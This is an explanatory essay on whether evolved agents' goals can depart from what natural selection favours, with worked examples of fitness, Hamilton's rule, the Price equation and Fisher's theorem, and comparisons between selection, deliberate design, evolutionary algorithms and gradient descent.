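# Can an evolved agent's goals differ from what natural selection favours?

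## What are natural selection and fitness, and what would it mean to depart from them?

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. Natural selection explains how organs as intricate as the eye could arise without a designer. It also explains, at least in part, why animals feel hunger, sexual desire, fear and attachment to their young. Human beings also think about their desires, reject some of them and adopt other aims, such as finishing a novel or entering a convent. Some of those aims fit poorly with having children. Whether people who hold them have departed from what natural selection favours depends on what it favours and what counts as departing from it.

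### Three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what natural selection requires. In outline, individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). His 1970 and 1978 versions differ slightly in wording, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents them side by side.

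Darwin used a population of wolves as one of his examples of natural selection. Wolves with longer legs run faster and catch more prey, so fewer of them starve before they breed. Their pups tend to have long legs too, and over many generations long legs become the norm. This process depends on three conditions. If all the wolves have legs of the same length, leg length gives none of them an advantage. If pups do not inherit their parents' leg length, the advantage is not passed on. If leg length makes no difference to breeding, long legs become more common or rarer only by chance, which biologists call drift.

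Some edge cases don't fit Lewontin's conditions neatly. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that if two variants leave the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the faster one will spread. A population can also meet all the conditions without changing, for instance when selection holds two variants in a stable balance. Still, Arthur (2026), who wants a broader theory that would also cover ecosystems and clonal plants, says in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that Lewontin's conditions are generally accepted as a reasonable summary. None of the conditions requires a purpose, so longer legs can spread among wolves without the wolves or anything else wanting them to.

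### Fitness and relative fitness

Fitness is the expected number of offspring, or gene copies, that a variant leaves in the next generation, where "expected" means averaged over the ways things might have gone. If fitness were the actual number of offspring an organism has, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, which is an old complaint against Darwin's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports that philosophers of biology usually reply that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a healthy young wolf killed by lightning before it could reproduce was as fit as its surviving twin.

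Expected offspring in the next generation is a good enough measure of evolutionary success for most purposes, but no single number captures it. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, revisit a result of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane about a new mutation in a population of steady size. If its carriers average a fraction *s* more surviving offspring than everyone else, and *s* is small, the mutation has only about a 2*s* probability of becoming established. A mutation with a 10% advantage is therefore lost roughly four times out of five, because chance wipes out the few early carriers. Fluctuation over time also slows growth. A type that leaves two offspring every year multiplies fourfold in two years, while a type that alternates between one and three multiplies only threefold, even though it also averages two.

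Whether a variant spreads depends on its relative fitness, which is its fitness divided by the population's average. If a variant's share of the population is $p$, its fitness is $w$ and the average is $\bar w$, then its expected share in the next generation is $p\,w/\bar w$.

If ten individuals of type A, with a fitness of 3, and ten of type B, with a fitness of 4, reproduce asexually, their average fitness is 3.5. B's relative fitness is therefore 4/3.5, or about 1.14, and its share of the population rises from 50% to 57% in one generation. The ratio of B to A is multiplied by 4/3 every generation, so after seven generations it is $(4/3)^7$, or about 7.5 to 1, and B makes up 88% of the population.

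The raw counts look rather different. Provided the food holds out, there are by then 163,840 Bs and 21,870 As. Type A has grown more than two-thousandfold and has still gone from half the population to an eighth of it. Meanwhile B's relative fitness has slipped from 1.14 to 1.03 although B itself has not changed, because B now makes up most of the average against which biologists measure it. If a type C with a fitness of 5 turned up, B would sooner or later start to lose ground. (This is one reason why biologists argue over whether selection maximises anything.)

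### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Worker bees are sterile, so their fitness is zero on a simple count of offspring. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how selection could still favour their behaviour. A gene that leads a worker to help its mother reproduce can spread because the additional sisters produced are likely to carry the same gene. Hamilton's measure, inclusive fitness, is an organism's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by how closely related they are.

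Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) contrasts the offspring an organism has with the offspring it causes. Suppose a bird has three chicks, one of which exists only because a brother helped, and the bird helps the brother raise one extra chick. Its personal fitness is 3. Its inclusive fitness is 2.5, counting 2 for the chicks it produced without help and ½ for the brother's extra chick. Hamilton subtracted the third chick because it already counts towards the brother's total.

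From this comes Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a helping trait when

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and $r$ is the relatedness between them. For full siblings $r$ is ½ and for first cousins it is ⅛. Haldane is supposed to have joked about laying down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, and those are exactly the numbers at which such a sacrifice breaks even. As Rubin stresses, $r$ measures similarity relative to the rest of the population. If every bird in the wood already carried the helping gene, help given to any of them would reach a carrier, and the gene's share would not move.

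Biologists have measured all three quantities in the wild less often than one might expect. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, could do it because their group had followed one population of these small birds in Sheffield since 1994. Predators destroy most long-tailed tit nests. A pair that fails late in the season does not try again, and some of the failed parents, mostly males, go and feed another pair's chicks. Hatchwell and colleagues counted surviving sons, since most daughters leave the area. One helper added about 0.29 surviving sons to a brood, and the average relatedness of helper to brood, from genetic markers, was 0.16. That gives

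$$rb \approx 0.16 \times 0.29 \approx 0.047.$$

The cost to the helper, from a lower chance of living to breed again, was about 0.029 in the same units, so the rule holds on the central estimates. It would fail at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the benefit, 0.11 sons, where $rb$ would be about 0.018.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in any average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The derivation is short. Give each parent $i$ a trait value $z_i$ and a number of offspring $w_i$, and write $E$ for the average over parents, so that $\bar z = E(z)$ and $\bar w = E(w)$. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the amount by which the offspring of parent $i$ differ, on average, from that parent. The average among all offspring counts each parent's contribution $w_i$ times:

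$$\bar z' = \frac{E[w(z + \Delta z)]}{\bar w}.$$

Multiply both sides by $\bar w$ and subtract $\bar w \bar z$. With $\Delta \bar z = \bar z' - \bar z$, this leaves

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \big[E(wz) - \bar w \bar z\big] + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of $w$ and $z$, so

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

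The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term, which biologists call transmission, covers any tendency of offspring to differ from their parents, for example through mutation.

An example with four wolves shows how the equation works. Their legs measure 70, 72, 74 and 76 cm, an average of 73 cm. For simplicity, each pup has a single parent. The wolves have 0, 2, 2 and 4 pups respectively, an average of 2, and each pup's legs grow to be 0.5 cm shorter than its parent's. The average of $wz$ is (0 + 144 + 148 + 304)/4 = 149, and $\bar w \bar z$ is 146, so the selection term is +3. The transmission term is −0.5 × 2 = −1. The sum is 2, and dividing by $\bar w = 2$ gives a rise of 1 cm in average leg length. Measuring the pups directly gives the same answer, because two at 71.5 cm, two at 73.5 cm and four at 75.5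 cm average 74 cm, which is 1 cm more than the parents' average.

If the pups instead fall short of their parents by 1.5 cm, the transmission term becomes −3, the two terms cancel, and average leg length stays at 73 for as long as this continues. The philosopher Samir Okasha counts such a population as undergoing natural selection even though it does not evolve. That seems right, since the long-legged wolves still leave more pups. However, $w$ here is the number of pups each wolf actually had, so with only four wolves, a good part of the covariance could be due to luck.

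Nothing in the derivation is specific to living things. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls the equation a notational description of change and applies it to both learning algorithms and organisms. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, works through an example with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper handles all three roughly, which lowers the quality of each by 0.05, and buys the best one. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket. This rise of 0.35 is the sum of +0.4 from selection and −0.05 from handling. The same arithmetic applies to the hard winter that starved the short-legged wolves, even though the winter, unlike the shopper, had no preference. Both processes have a selection criterion, which is whatever a selecting process in fact favours, whether or not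 anyone intends it. The shopper's criterion is quality, and natural selection's is, roughly, inclusive fitness relative to the rest of the population.

### The cause of a goal and its content

The trait $z$ can be the strength of a desire, such as a bird's urge to feed the young in its nest. If birds with a stronger urge raise more surviving young, the covariance is positive and the urge spreads. The cause of the urge in today's birds is then its past effect on reproduction. Its content is what it is directed at, the chicks in the nest.

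Cuckoos exploit the difference between what a host bird responds to and what natural selection favours. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the host feeds the hatchling because a chick in the nest triggers feeding. For the host's ancestors, such a chick was usually their own. Long-tailed tits similarly rely on a cue, in their case sound. They learn family calls while growing up and later prefer to help birds with those calls, which doesn't require the concept of a gene.

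A mother's love for her child may have evolved because it helped spread her genes, but that doesn't mean she "really" wants to spread them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* recounts an argument for this by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose that taking good care of children raises inclusive fitness. Parents who truly care about their children's welfare will probably leave more descendants than parents who pretend to care or don't care at all, so selection will favour the true carers. The better this explanation works, the less reason there is to suppose that parents have a hidden reproductive motive. Motives and effects on fitness can also vary separately. A person can sincerely help someone without changing that person's fitness, or raise another's fitness a good deal while acting from pure self-interest.

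One way to identify an agent's goal is to ask what the agent would choose if that goal no longer matched what natural selection favours. For example, a father learns that the hospital gave him the wrong baby ten years ago. If he goes on loving the child he raised, his goal was never to spread copies of his genes.

### Departure in aim, in conduct and in outcome

**Departure in aim** means that the agent wants something other than what the selection criterion favours. For example, a mother who wants her children to be healthy and happy, and has never thought about gene copies, has departed in aim no matter how many grandchildren she has. Departure in this sense is nearly universal. Nobody before Hamilton could have aimed at inclusive fitness under that description, and other animals presumably still can't.

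**Departure in conduct** means that the agent acts in ways that lower its score on the selection criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a couple who adopt a child instead of having their own. The child is generally unrelated to them and they can expect little in return, so neither kinship nor reciprocity makes up for the lost fitness. Conduct lowers fitness only compared with something else the agent could have done, so a couple who cannot have children do not lower their fitness by adopting. Whether conduct counts as a departure also depends on how fitness is measured. A long-tailed tit that feeds its brother's chicks lowers its own expected number of offspring but, if Hatchwell and colleagues' figures hold for it, raises its inclusive fitness.

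**Departure in outcome** means that the lineage or population of such agents does badly by the selection criterion. Suppose a couple long for a large clan and raise four children to adulthood, but all four remain childless. The couple's aim was about as close to the criterion as human aims get, and their conduct served it, but their line still ends. "Does badly" can mean shrinking in number or shrinking as a share of the population. As types A and B showed, a lineage can grow in number for generations while its share shrinks.

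Most combinations of these three kinds of departure are possible. A teenager who wants sex but dreads a baby may become a father, in which case his aim departs from what selection favours but his conduct raises his fitness. Someone who wants as many descendants as possible has not departed in aim, but departs in conduct if they wait too long for the ideal partner and have none.

Much of the dispute over whether humans have broken away from natural selection comes from confusing conduct, outcome and aim. One side cites contraception, which is evidence about conduct. The other replies that there are eight billion people, which is evidence about outcome, but only in absolute numbers. A third party remarks that hardly anyone cares about gene frequencies, which concerns aim. All of these observations can be true at once. The mistake is to use evidence about one to settle a question about another,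 for example by inferring that people want what selection favours because the population is large, or that their descendants will dwindle because they want other things.

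## How does selection search, and how does that differ from deliberate design?

Biologists often describe natural selection as a search through possible organisms. The comparison is useful because new variants keep appearing and only some last, though nobody is looking for anything.

When a bacterium in a patient on antibiotics divides, it copies its DNA, and the copy sometimes contains an error, or mutation. Most mutations make no difference or do harm. Very occasionally, one changes the protein that the drug attacks, so that the drug no longer sticks to it. The bacterium with that mutation goes on dividing while its neighbours die. Its descendants inherit the altered protein, and the cycle repeats, with new mutations starting from the altered version.

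Biologists call mutations random, meaning that a mutation does not become more likely because the organism would benefit from it. *Reconsidering the goals of evolution education* argues that only the origin of variation is random, not the outcome, in response to the common creationist argument that an eye could not have arisen by chance. The outcome is not random because selection retains useful variants, and the effect of this retention can be quantified.

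### What retention adds

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a computer program that starts with a random string of 28 letters and spaces and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. The program picks the copy that most resembles the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" from *Hamlet*, then repeats the process with that copy. In one run it reached the line in 43 generations.

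Arthur works out the waiting times for a simpler version, a lock with 23 letter wheels (the same line without its spaces) that someone spins once a second. If all the wheels must come right at once, the expected wait is $26^{23}$ seconds, or about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half. Even if the letters must be fixed one at a time from left to right, the wait is only about ten minutes, since each of the 23 letters takes 26 seconds on average.

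Adding searchers hardly helps if partial successes don't accumulate. A billion people who each tried a billion random strings could expect to find a particular phrase only if it had about 12 letters or fewer. Retention also has to be fairly reliable, because if the search loses correct letters as fast as it finds them, it is no better than guessing.

### Most improvements disappear

Dawkins's program always keeps the best string, but natural populations lose most new beneficial mutations. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a 2*s* chance of becoming established, using a method that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had brought into genetics a few years earlier. Charlesworth (2022) explains the reasoning in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*.

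Suppose the population stays the same size, so that an ordinary individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, and a carrier of a mutation with advantage $s$ leaves $1+s$. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events), the chance that the first carrier leaves no surviving offspring is $e^{-(1+s)}$. This chance is 33% for a mutation with a 10% advantage and 37% for one with no advantage, so the benefit makes little difference in the first generation.

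Now let $\pi$ be the chance that the mutation's line survives for good. The line dies out only if the line of every one of the first carrier's offspring dies out. The number of offspring whose lines survive also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of $(1+s)\pi$, and the chance that this number is zero gives

$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}.$$

When $s$ and $\pi$ are small, the right-hand side is roughly $1-(1+s)\pi+\pi^2/2$. Cancelling terms leaves $s\pi \approx \pi^2/2$, and so $\pi \approx 2s$.

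A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of taking hold, and must arise about 50 times, on average, before one copy does. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance more generally as $2s/\rho^2$, where $s$ is the advantage and $\rho^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring. In the Moran model, a standard model in which individuals die and reproduce one at a time, that variance is about 2, so the chance falls to about 1%. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, accordingly put the chance of losing such a mutation at 99%.

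Once a mutation is common, chance is unlikely to remove all its carriers at once. But luck partly determines which beneficial mutations become common. Charlesworth's example is human resistance to malaria, where different populations facing the same disease have different protective mutations.

### Each step has to pay

As Dawkins himself pointed out, the more serious fault in his program is that it compares every string with a target phrase the programmer chose beforehand. A string with half its letters right is still gibberish, and it survives only because it is closer to that phrase. In nature, a half-formed wing spreads only if it is already useful, for instance by keeping its owner warm.

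Arthur defends the model as a way to ask how long it would take to reach something complicated from a simple start. For that question, a fixed target does little harm as long as a workable route exists. But the model misrepresents natural selection if we take the target to represent something that selection is heading towards.

Arthur uses a word puzzle to illustrate the problem of finding a workable route. Changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any string is allowed. If every string along the way must be an English word, it takes five: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Some pairs of words have no such path between them. Evolution is under a similar restriction, because each organism along the way must be able to live and breed.

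Computer scientists call this kind of procedure hill climbing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, reviewing *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996) in the London Review of Books, compared it to a game in which a player takes a random step, stays there if someone calls "warmer" and goes back if someone calls "colder". The player can get stuck at a local maximum, a spot from which every step is colder even though there are warmer places further off.

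Slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by drift, and a mutation that starts out harmful can become useful once other mutations join it. In the simulations in *From Bad to Good*, some mutations that were harmful when they first appeared later spread to at least 95% of the population. But selection can't favour a large loss of fitness now for the sake of a benefit a thousand generations later.

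Organisms also have to keep working while they change, so evolution modifies old structures rather than redesigning them. For example, the recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, it branches off a larger nerve in the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and runs back up to the throat. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route past the heart to the gills. As necks grew longer in the descendants of fish, the heart ended up further from the head, and the nerve, still hooked around its artery, grew longer too. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. Each extra centimetre did little harm, while moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a drastic change in how the embryo develops.

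The human eye has a similar flaw. Its nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a gap in those cells, which produces a blind spot. An octopus's fibres lie behind the cells, so it has no blind spot. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* attributes the difference to the fact that no one rationally engineered the finished product.

### How far such a search can get

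The eye works impressively well despite its flaws, and Darwin's critics have long doubted that small, immediately useful changes could produce one. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, worked out a sequence of such changes and calculated how long it would take.

Nilsson and Pelger's model of how an eye could evolve starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer on top and dark pigment underneath. The patch sinks into a cup, which lets the animal tell where light is coming from. The opening of the cup then narrows, which gives a dim, rough image, as in a pinhole camera. Finally, the protein in the opening becomes denser and forms a lens. Nilsson and Pelger split the route into changes of 1% in a length, a width or a protein density, and used optics to check that each stage could resolve more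 detail than the one before. The whole route took 1,829 of these changes.

To turn steps into generations, they made three assumptions:

- Half of the variation in each trait is heritable.
- The trait's standard deviation is only 1% of its average.
- Selection is weak, with an intensity of 0.01. (This means that the parents of the next generation differ from the population's average by a hundredth of a standard deviation.)

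Multiplying the three numbers gives a change of 0.005% per generation. All the steps together amount to a factor of $1.01^{1829}$, or about 80 million, and the number of generations $n$ needed to reach it follows from

$$1.00005^{\,n} \approx 80{,}000{,}000, \qquad n \approx 364{,}000.$$

At one generation a year, which is realistic for many small sea animals, this is less than 400,000 years, while animals have existed for well over 500 million years.

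*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, though people often describe it as a computer simulation. It involved no virtual animals competing or breeding. Nilsson and Pelger assumed that selection would favour sharper vision at every stage, that suitable variation would be available and that the animal already had light-sensitive cells and some way to use their signals. The result is good evidence that time is not the obstacle and that there is a route on which no step makes vision worse, at least as far as the optics go. It doesn't show that any real lineage took this route.

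Tiwary, Young and colleagues, including Nilsson, have since run an actual simulation in *What if eye...?* (2025). Their virtual animals had to find food among similar-looking "poison" objects. Each animal learned to use its eyes during its lifetime, and its score then influenced which eye designs appeared in the next generation. Image quality did not itself add to the score. When only pupil size could change, the pupils shrank towards pinholes, which gave a sharper but darker image, and performance levelled off. After 30 generations, the researchers also let the material in the opening vary in shape and in how strongly it bent light. Performance dropped at first because the early shapes scattered light, but over the following generations recognisable lenses appeared and the pupils widened again.

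The eyes that evolved depended heavily on the task. In a separate experiment, the virtual animals all started with one eye with a single light sensor. Those that had to tell food from poison ended up with two forward-facing eyes with 225 sensors each, while those that had to get through a maze quickly ended up with seven small eyes spread around the body.

### What a designer does differently

A lens designer, by contrast, would start from a description of what the lens should do, calculate how various shapes bend light and reject most of the shapes on paper. Perhaps three would reach the workshop. If none was good enough, the designer could give up on lenses and try a curved mirror.

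In deliberate design, somebody represents a goal, predicts what would achieve it and chooses accordingly. The essay *Optimisation* calls this kind of process predictive and contrasts it with selective processes, such as the evolution of antibiotic resistance. Both are optimisers in the sense that they search among possibilities and keep those that score higher on some measure. A designer can discard a bad plan while it is still on paper, whereas an organism with a bad mutation dies or fails to reproduce. A designer can also accept a stage that is useless in itself, such as the hole builders dig before they put up a house.

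Selection and deliberate design also respond differently to new circumstances. A hacker who finds that a bank has changed its software can work out a new way in. Bacteria that resist one antibiotic may have no defence against a drug that works differently until another chance mutation provides one. *Optimisation* concludes that the products of selection generally cope poorly with conditions unlike those that shaped them. That seems too strong for animals with brains because, as several readers pointed out in the comments, selection has also produced creatures that learn and predict.

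One of those readers asked whether prediction is itself a kind of selection, in which a person considers several hypotheses and keeps the ones that fit. This is often a fair description of how people think, but the person is discarding ideas about the world, and can do so before anything has happened. The person's goal also helps to explain what they do, even if they never achieve it, whereas an adaptation exists because of what earlier versions of it did.

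Engineers often patch old designs too, because starting again is expensive. However, they can estimate what a fresh start would gain and sometimes decide it's worth the money.

### Breeding, evolutionary algorithms and AlphaEvolve

Many processes combine selection with foresight. A dog breeder who wants a smaller terrier decides which dogs will mate, but the variation still comes from mutation and the reshuffling of genes, and the breeder's wishes don't influence either. Breeders also don't decide how the animals' bodies will produce the desired result. Chicken breeders selected for rapid growth, and many of today's meat chickens gain weight so fast that they have trouble walking. Breeding can rely more on prediction, however. Cattle breeders now use DNA tests to estimate how much milk a bull's daughters will give before he has any.

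In an evolutionary algorithm, variation and selection happen inside a computer. The programmer writes a function that scores candidate solutions, such as designs for an aerial. The program generates a population of candidates, favours those with high scores, changes or recombines them, and repeats. This is useful when it's easy to score a design but hard to calculate how to improve it. Tiwary and colleagues' virtual animals also evolved this way. The researchers wrote the tasks and decided which features could mutate, but they didn't design the lens that evolved.

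Programmers can also remove some of the waste in natural selection. In Otwinowski and LaMont's algorithm, a candidate's weight in the population depends only on its score, so a good candidate never disappears by bad luck. But if selection is too strong, a few similar candidates soon dominate, and the search can settle on an inferior solution. Otwinowski and LaMont therefore had the program adjust the strength of selection to keep the population's diversity constant. When they set the diversity too low, the search still stopped short of the best solution on their test problems.

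AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is closer to deliberate design. It keeps a collection of computer programs and their scores. A language model reads some of the better programs and proposes changes, and other software runs and scores the new versions. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying a well-known 1969 method twice takes 49. The language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so it can make informed guesses about which changes will help. But it can't reliably tell which guesses are right, so the system still has to test them. The people who set the problem decide how to measure success.

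### The mathematics that selection shares with learning

Suppose that variant $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a population and grows at a rate $f_i$, and that $F$ is the average growth rate. Then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - F),$$

which is the earlier rule for a variant's share, written for continuous time. Otwinowski and LaMont use a known result to connect this equation with optimisation. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which it rises most steeply. Which direction that is depends on how one measures the size of a step, and a standard measure for population shares counts a change from 1% to 2% as larger than one from 50% to 51%. On that measure, selection moves the population in exactly the direction in which average fitness rises most steeply, which mathematicians call the natural gradient. The result assumes that each variant's fitness stays the same over time and doesn't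 depend on how common the variants are.

Frank puts selection and a long list of learning algorithms into a single formula, which he derives from the Price equation and calls the force-metric-bias law:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in the average trait. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of fitness against the trait, the metric $\mathbf{M}$ is the amount of variation in the trait, the bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes between parents and offspring, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise.

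For example, the four wolves with legs of 70, 72, 74 and 76 cm have a variance in leg length of 5 cm². Their relative fitnesses were 0, 1, 1 and 2, so fitness rises by 0.3 per centimetre on average, and selection contributes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 cm. The pups' legs grew to be 0.5 cm shorter than their parents', so the bias is −0.5 cm. The total change is 1 cm, as before. Here, Lewontin's condition of variation means that $\mathbf{M}$ must not be zero.

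Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, fits the same formula. The network has many adjustable parameters, and a loss function measures how bad its outputs are. At each step the computer works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and makes it. Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance against the parameters, and $\mathbf{M}$ is a number that sets the size of the step. Newton's method also accounts for how quickly the slope changes. Otwinowski and LaMont show that if a population's traits follow a bell curve, prolonged selection moves the average to roughly where one step of Newton's method would put it, although the approximation fails once little variation is left. Frank notes that evolution determines $\mathbf{M}$ in living populations, while people choose it for their algorithms.

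Arthur goes further and counts gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, because the parameters keep changing, poor settings change faster than good ones, and each setting resembles the last. He concedes that the changes are not random, since the gradient steers them, but thinks including such cases does little harm. One reader of *Optimisation* objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no competition and no rejection. Another replied that it picks one from all the possible small steps and that, like natural selection, it has little or no foresight.

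Natural selection and gradient descent both make local improvements, and neither can plan to accept a temporary loss for a later gain. They differ in how they find the direction of improvement. Gradient descent calculates it before each step, while a population finds it only because some of its members leave more offspring than others. Whether to call both processes "selection" is mostly a choice of words.

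The shared mathematics doesn't imply that the processes share a purpose. Frank's law only divides up change, as does the Price equation, which fits the apple shopper and the hard winter equally well. A company that trains a neural network to recognise tumours writes the loss function with that aim in mind, whereas biologists work out the wolves' fitnesses afterwards by counting pups. The formula also doesn't determine what the resulting animal or network will pursue.

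## Is fitness a fixed target that selection maximises?

Biologists who study animal behaviour often take it for granted that natural selection maximises fitness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, quotes several textbooks that use this as a working assumption. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, are mostly unconvinced. The disagreement matters because it is hard to say how far a creature has departed from a target if the target moves or doesn't exist.

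### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he compared to the second law of thermodynamics. In its modern form, the theorem is that the part of the change in average fitness that is due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. For a population with separate generations,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{NS}}\,\bar w = \frac{V_A}{\bar w}.$$

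To find $V_A$, biologists estimate how much each gene adds to fitness on average, add up these effects for the genes that each individual carries, and take the variance of the totals. (In continuous time, where fitness is a growth rate, there is no division by $\bar w$.)

The asexual types A and B, with fitnesses of 3 and 4, show why a variance appears. Since type $i$'s new share is $p_i w_i/\bar w$, the new average is $E(w^2)/\bar w$ if each type's fitness stays the same, so the average has risen by

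$$\frac{E(w^2)-\bar w^2}{\bar w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}.$$

With equal numbers of A and B, the variance in fitness is 0.25 and the average is 3.5, so average fitness rises by about 0.07. Counting directly gives the same answer, since a population that is 43% A and 57% B has an average fitness of 3.57.

A variance can't be negative, so the theorem looks like a proof that average fitness never falls. For about forty years most population geneticists read it that way, and concluded that it held only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, showed that Fisher had meant only part of the change. The average fitness of a population is the sum, over all its genes, of each gene's frequency $p$ times its average effect on fitness $b$. Both can change. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, gets the split in one line from the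 product rule, with a prime marking the next generation:

$$\Delta\bar w = \sum b\,\Delta p + \sum p'\,\Delta b.$$

The sum containing $\Delta p$ is what Fisher meant by the increase due to natural selection. It covers changes in gene frequencies with every gene's effect held constant, and it equals $V_A/\bar w$. The sum containing $\Delta b$ covers changes in the effects themselves, which Fisher attributed to the environment. He took "environment" to include crowding, other species and even the other genes in the population.

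On Price's reading, selection always tends to make a population fitter under the conditions "that existed an instant earlier". But the conditions keep changing, and average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

Fisher knew that average fitness could not keep rising. If fitness is a growth rate, a species whose average stayed well above zero would overrun the earth, and one whose average stayed below zero would die out. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to an equation that Fisher gave a few pages after the theorem:

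$$\frac{dM}{dt} = W - D - \frac{M}{C}.$$

Here $M$ is average fitness, $W$ is the genetic variance, $D$ is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and $M/C$ is the effect of crowding. If $W$ equals $D$ and $M$ is zero, average fitness does not change, however strong selection is.

### Selection that lowers average fitness

Suppose asexual individuals meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Their choices determine how many offspring they have. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator has none and the defector has 5. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

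If a fraction $x$ of the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of $3x$ and defectors have a fitness of $5x + (1-x) = 1+4x$. Defectors are ahead by $1+x$ whatever the mixture, so they always spread. The average is

$$\bar w = x(3x) + (1-x)(1+4x) = 1 + 3x - x^2,$$

which falls all the way from 3 to 1 as $x$ goes from 1 to 0. It doesn't take long, even if only one individual in a hundred defects at the start:

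| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperators' fitness | Defectors' fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 93% | 2.78 | 4.71 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 58% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 12 | 3% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Fisher's theorem still holds here. When half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3. The average is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625, so the theorem gives a rise of 0.25, the variance divided by the average. If the fitnesses stayed the same, the next generation, with one cooperator in three, would average 2.5. But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, so the fitnesses drop to 1 and 2.33, which lowers the average by 0.61, to 1.89.

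The result depends on individuals meeting at random. If they met their own type half the time and a random partner otherwise, roughly as full siblings would, cooperators would spread instead, in line with Hamilton's rule.

Selection is frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common the variants are. For example, if a few plants in a population of bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients, so plants with trunks spread. But a trunk takes a lot of energy, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

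In some bacteria, three strains replace one another in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote can kill off a strain that makes neither. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so a strain that makes only the antidote takes over. Then the antidote is a waste too, because no bacteria are making the toxin, so a strain that makes neither takes over and the toxin becomes useful again. Selection therefore can't always be raising some fixed score of the population's make-up, because the population could then never return to an earlier state.

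Baez (2021) proved a version of Fisher's theorem that covers these cases, since it lets each type's fitness be any continuous function of the numbers of all the types. In this version, the variance in fitness determines how fast the population's make-up changes, but not whether average fitness goes up.

### Does the partial change mean anything?

Price thought Fisher's theorem was correct but less important than Fisher believed, and hoped someone would find a theorem about fitness measured against a fixed standard. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, replies that Fisher wanted to separate natural selection from everything else that changes a population, and that this requires leaving things out.

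Some changes in a population have to be left out when measuring the effect of selection. If plants switch from crossing with each other to fertilising themselves, they produce different combinations of the same genes. This can alter the population's average height even if every plant leaves equally many offspring, so the change can't be credited to selection. The same reshuffling can alter average fitness. Grafen also excludes changes in what a gene does from one year to the next, on the grounds that this year's selection depends only on this year's fitnesses.

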